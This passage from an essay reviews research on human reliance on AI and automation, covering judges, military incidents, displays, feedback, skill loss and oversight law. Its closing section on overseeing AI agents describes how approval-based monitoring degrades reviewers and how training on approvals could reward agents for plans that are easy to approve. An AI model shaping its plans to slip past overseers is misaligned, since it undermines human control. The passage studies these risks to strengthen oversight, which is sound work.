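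Rejecting such a tool outright would also have a downside. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case, while the students had ten minutes and a checklist. The court had rejected none of the 92 real requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

A general dislike of AI doesn't predict how experts will treat a particular piece of advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI. A list of which answers were correct let them work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58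 if it supposedly came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

The teachers therefore relied too much on the harsh AI, although on average they were unwilling to let AI grade. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent, but this fits poorly with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations. Whether the mark was labelled as coming from AI or a colleague mattered less than the mark itself, which moved teachers well away from the fair mark in either case.

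### Judges and risk scores

All of these studies could compare people's decisions with a right answer, which courts often lack. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such scores in 2011. Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Racial disparities in detention did not change once she allowed for regional trends. Albright (2019), looking at bail terms in the same state, found that judges overrode recommendations to release defendants without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

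Some overrides are mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Estimates like these need strong assumptions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) calculated that a model could have reduced crime by defendants awaiting trial in New York by up to 25% without jailing more people. The judges in that study never saw the model's predictions, although Gor and colleagues cite it as a case of judges ignoring helpful AI recommendations.

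A judge may also override a risk score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores implied. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated them as less to blame. Anyone who evaluated these sentences by reoffending alone would count that leniency as underreliance, even though the judges were weighing a factor that the score leaves out.

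### USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Writers on military AI often present this as automation bias. In *Wired for War* (2009), for example, P. W. Singer describes a crew that trusted its computer over the hard data.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found nearly the opposite. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing throughout, and the system had worked as designed. Crew members nevertheless reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and an operator had misread an identification signal, which led them to believe the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The inquiry pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data.

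The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The crew disregarded correct information from the system, which fits the definition of underreliance, but there is little sign that they distrusted it. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the system misidentified aircraft. Training a crew to doubt its computer might help with the Patriot problem, but it would not have prevented the shootdown of Flight 655.

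### When the system is better than its checker

The inquiry could use recordings to establish what the airliner was doing, but often the only check on a system is a person who is less accurate than it is. Suppose a system answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly and its checker 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. The system will be right and the checker wrong on 98 questions, and the reverse will be true on 18. When they disagree, the checker is wrong about five times out of six. A checker who always overrides the system will therefore add 98 errors and fix 18, while one who always defers will miss 18 errors they could have caught.

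Measurements of reliance have the same weakness, because they depend on an answer key that someone may have gotten wrong. Suppose a model solves a long physics problem correctly, but the human solution in the key contains a mistake. A physicist who accepted the model's answer would look overreliant, and one who rejected it would look suitably careful. Asking a more senior physicist would not necessarily fix this. Someone would have to check the calculation to find the step where the two solutions first differ.

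## What changes reliance: displays, feedback, practice and oversight rules

A remedy can raise accuracy without making anyone a better judge of advice. If a system is right more often than its users, they will get better results by deferring to it more. To help people tell right advice from wrong, a remedy has to widen the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. This gap is resolution applied to behaviour. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) measure it more precisely, but they require the answer each person gave before seeing the advice, which many studies don't record.

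### Explanations and other displays

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, its specifications and both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate verdicts, an explanation, or both. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that it was correct.

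| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The fullest display raised accuracy by five points but barely changed the gap. People mostly just followed the AI more often, and they would have scored 75% by always following it.

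When people saw that the separate verdicts agreed, they followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%), but also wrong advice (75.0%, up from 62.5%). Seeing the verdicts disagree changed almost nothing. People may have taken the verdicts for two independent opinions, although both came from the same model. The alarm on the Royal Majesty was unreliable for a similar reason, since it compared two positions calculated from the same readings.

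Explanations do not always improve reliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested them with an AI about as accurate as its users and found that they made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same for explanations written by chatbots. In that study, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced overreliance when people noticed them. Unlike an explanation, a source lets the reader check the answer against something other than the system's own output.

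### Confidence scores and hedged wording

A chatbot can also warn people that it may be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". People in this group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges, and their accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 63.9%. These figures imply that the hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from roughly two-thirds to a half, without reducing acceptance of right ones.

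The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The improvement probably came from extra checking, since people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even so, they were no more accurate than people who had no AI (74.2%), and they took longer. Impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

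More detailed warnings can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions, with half of the AI's answers wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram that scored each step of the reasoning, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted. Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With the diagram, people opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, apparently because the diagram looked like a check in itself. None of the displays improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and changing how a score is displayed can't correct an inaccurate score.

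Users also disagree about what confidence scores mean. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. In an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom rated a single answer, confidence labels and source icons had only small effects on trust, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on the answers.

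Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person hedges but warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and should be tested with a system's actual users. The diagram that discouraged checking is an example of a remedy backfiring.

### Forcing people to think, and paying them

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see them.

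When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time, against 48% for people in the forcing designs. Across all meals, the two groups identified the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%), so people in the forcing designs must also have followed right advice less often (by subtraction, about 67% of the time, against 72% for the others). The gap between following right and wrong advice was therefore roughly 19 points with the forcing designs and 8 without them, a much clearer improvement than any display of used-car verdicts produced. But when the AI was wrong, people with no AI did better than either group.

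Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences were not statistically significant. A company that chose a design by user ratings might still choose badly, because people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found a similar mismatch between ratings and results among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, but participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful.

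Payment also makes people more careful. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who stood to win or lose 10 cents per answer asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 for unpaid participants. Payment raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14% in the three experiments that used it. In the last one, the advice appeared automatically, so paid participants must have rejected more of it. But almost all the advice was wrong, so a person who distrusted everything would have improved just as much. To find out whether payment makes people more discerning, researchers would have to test it with a mixture of good and bad advice.

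### Feedback

People can hardly learn when to trust a system if they never find out when it was wrong, and most experiments do not tell them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 (Hedges' g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). The lack of feedback may be one reason they did worse.

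The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combinations outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54). In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference on average.

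Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people had both explanations and this feedback (g = 0.30), but did worse when people had explanations without feedback (g = -0.31).

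This is a plausible reason why explanations so often fail, but the evidence for it is tentative. The 95% interval for the first figure, -0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that gave it may have differed from the others in ways that the reanalysis could not correct for. An experiment that gave feedback to a random half of its participants would resolve much of this uncertainty.

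Useful feedback is also scarce at work. A radiologist, for example, may not learn of a missed tumour for a year. Planted errors can provide some feedback if reviewers find out afterwards which ones they missed.

### Practice and skill loss

Better displays and feedback are little help if people can no longer do the task themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a process leaves its operators with two jobs, watching it and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose the skill to take over because they seldom use it. Takeovers also tend to happen in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors won't have done. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation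 may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on simulators, though she noted that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

Air France Flight 447 followed this pattern. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning then stopped because the measured speed was too low for the system to treat as valid. It came back when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response to a stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and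 a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

French investigators found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in handling unreliable airspeed readings. Less trust in the autopilot would not have helped, since it had already disconnected. In 2013, Asiana Flight 214 crashed on approach to San Francisco, killing three passengers. The crew had let the Boeing 777 get too slow after the pilot flying unintentionally disabled the automatic speed control he was counting on.

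Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres lost skill after the centres started using AI to spot polyps. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI.

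Critics doubted that AI was the cause. Johan Hulleman, a psychologist, thought three months was too short a time to lose a skill built over decades. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study also did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI. The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. The study gives good reason to track doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI eroded their skill.

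For generative AI, the best evidence concerns skills people fail to acquire. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. There is much less evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have, because finding out would take months or years of testing them without AI.

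### Military training

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to rely on it too much than people who know nothing about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If training has the same effect, a one-hour introduction to AI could turn underreliance into overreliance. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone, and its participants were members of the public.

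The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires training that teaches operators and commanders what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also recommends qualification standards for users. Patriot crews had plenty of training, but it taught them to trust the software. A qualification test would therefore need to include cases in which the system is wrong. It would also need enough cases in which the system is right, so that crews who reject everything would fail.

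### Oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

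Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since the students Skitka tested still made many commission errors after learning about it. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and it does not mention the opposite problem, people rejecting good advice.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that most require people to do things they can't do reliably, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argued that these policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person overseeing it, and that person takes the blame when it fails. Green would require agencies to show, before deploying an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that evidence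 and approve or reject the system.

One reply is that tests before deployment cover only the failures that testers think of, so someone still has to watch for the rest. Another is that overseers do more than catch errors. A caseworker can hear an explanation that the data leave out, and the Virginia judges treated a defendant's youth as a reason for leniency even though being young raised the risk score. Both are good reasons to keep people involved, and Green does not propose removing people. An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors if it relies on them for that, and it can state any other reasons it has for keeping a person involved.

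It is harder to decide what baseline Green's proposal should use. By the averages in Vaccaro and colleagues, a typical combination of person and AI would pass when compared with the person alone, but fail when compared with whichever of the two does better alone. For a public agency replacing unaided staff, the comparison with a person alone is usually the relevant one, although it should count serious errors separately from minor ones.

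### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents carry out long series of actions and may ask their user to approve many of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such oversight "degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop reading them, and people who delegate a task gradually lose the ability to judge how well an agent does it. Developers may then worsen the problem by treating approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, which would reward agents for plans that are easy to approve.

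Experiments since the 1990s have shown that attention declines when people monitor automation alongside other work. There is much less evidence that experts lose their skills, and the colonoscopy study is disputed. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues expect some readers to object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and the person has to keep track of a whole plan to judge the request. They propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, approve related actions in batches, take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting errors to test whether reviewers still notice them. Cognitive forcing, such as recording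 one's own view first, has some experimental support, but the full set of measures is untested on agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well on the tests without reviewing any better.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and reducing approvals as an agent proves reliable. This would save people's attention for the decisions that need it, but a good record is evidence only about similar actions. If an agent has edited 1,000 files without a mistake, its error rate on such edits is probably below about 0.3%. That record is very weak evidence of what the agent would do with permission to delete a database,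 so deleting one should still require a person's approval.
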